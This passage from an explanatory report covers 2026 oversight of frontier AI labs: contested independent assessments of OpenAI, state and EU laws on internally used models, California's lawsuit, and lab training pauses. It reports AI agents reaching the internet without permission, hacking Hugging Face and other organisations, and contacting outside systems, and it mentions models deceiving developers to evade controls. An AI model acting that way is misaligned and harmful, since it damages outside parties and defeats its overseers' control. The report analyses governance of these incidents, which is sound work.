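Critics quickly objected that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other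 people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said the industry has no standard for this kind of work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticised OpenAI for approving members of some of the research teams. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because, according to a report the newsletter repeats, OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down.

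In early December the assessors joined the dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell who is right. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

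Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer pilot in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo couldn't reach a conclusion, it could at least say so publicly.

Employees may be careful about what they tell assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating whether they had leaked information to an outside researcher. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns. They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* also reports that Anthropic gave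 METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, but told staff not to share some categories of information, including the designs of its models.

According to the newsletter, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a serious gap if budgets and deadlines cause an accident. Investigators at General Motors and NASA could read memos and question managers. An assessor who can study a model but can't read employees' messages might find a dangerous behaviour without learning why the company let the run continue.

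### What the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover risks from internal use, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

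OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law and European rules. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, two days after one of the company's agents used Artifactory to reach the internet without permission. The company had a plan for models that get around oversight, but weeks passed before anyone stopped the agents.

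SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, though not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The July agents didn't physically hurt anyone and were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack. The state could answer that the test wasn't designed to provoke agents into deceiving the company.

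The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to colleagues who can act on it. An engineer on a product team who notices something odd might instead have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. Neither law clearly protects someone who tells an outside researcher.

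New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code adds outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for these models. The rules mainly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The July attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the rules might not have covered it.

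The state laws could also disappear. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the public would depend more on companies' voluntary promises. OpenAI already describes its outside assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.

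California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Bonta filed on 16 November, relies on older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the 80 incidents counted as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though a court could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than a penalty of that size.

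Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. This is a weak defence, because a danger that everyone knows about is easier to foresee. But if other labs share the problem, an order against one company may leave most of the danger in place. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

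Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step, which would close the legal gap around internal use. The law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic would give up less than if it acted alone.

### Did the brakes work before anyone was hurt?

| Action in 2026 | What led to it | Had outsiders already been affected? |
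|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | The Hugging Face attack and early findings about Astra | Yes |
| OpenAI paused training and tests of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October | An agent contacted an outside chatbot, after others had accessed government websites | Yes |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Its own researchers' concerns | Not by this model, as far as is known |
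| Anthropic suspended some tests that gave models internet access | Its agents had broken into other organisations | Yes |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January | A decision to raise its standards | No incident prompted it |

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping in time. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It was more persistent than earlier models, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the day before it published a statement citing the delay as an example of its caution. Seven weeks may have been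 enough to fix the problem, but outsiders could judge that better if OpenAI published both models' results on the tests that had worried its researchers.

Companies seem better at delaying a release or a new training run than at interrupting a test. A release can't go ahead until somebody approves it, while a running test continues unless somebody steps in. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests, when the company had to notice a problem and act within hours.

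The delays were a real sacrifice. OpenAI paused training in August while its quarterly operating loss was reportedly growing from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic announced its delay after raising $81 billion in its stock market debut, and both companies were under unusual public scrutiny. A company that was short of money and not under public scrutiny might not wait.

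OpenAI's reactions to breaches got faster. It took about three weeks to stop the tests after the alert of 27 June, but only 2.5 hours to respond in September. The September breach was much simpler, so the comparison overstates how much the new system helped. A 2.5-hour response could have cut the July attack short, but the agents might already have been inside by then.
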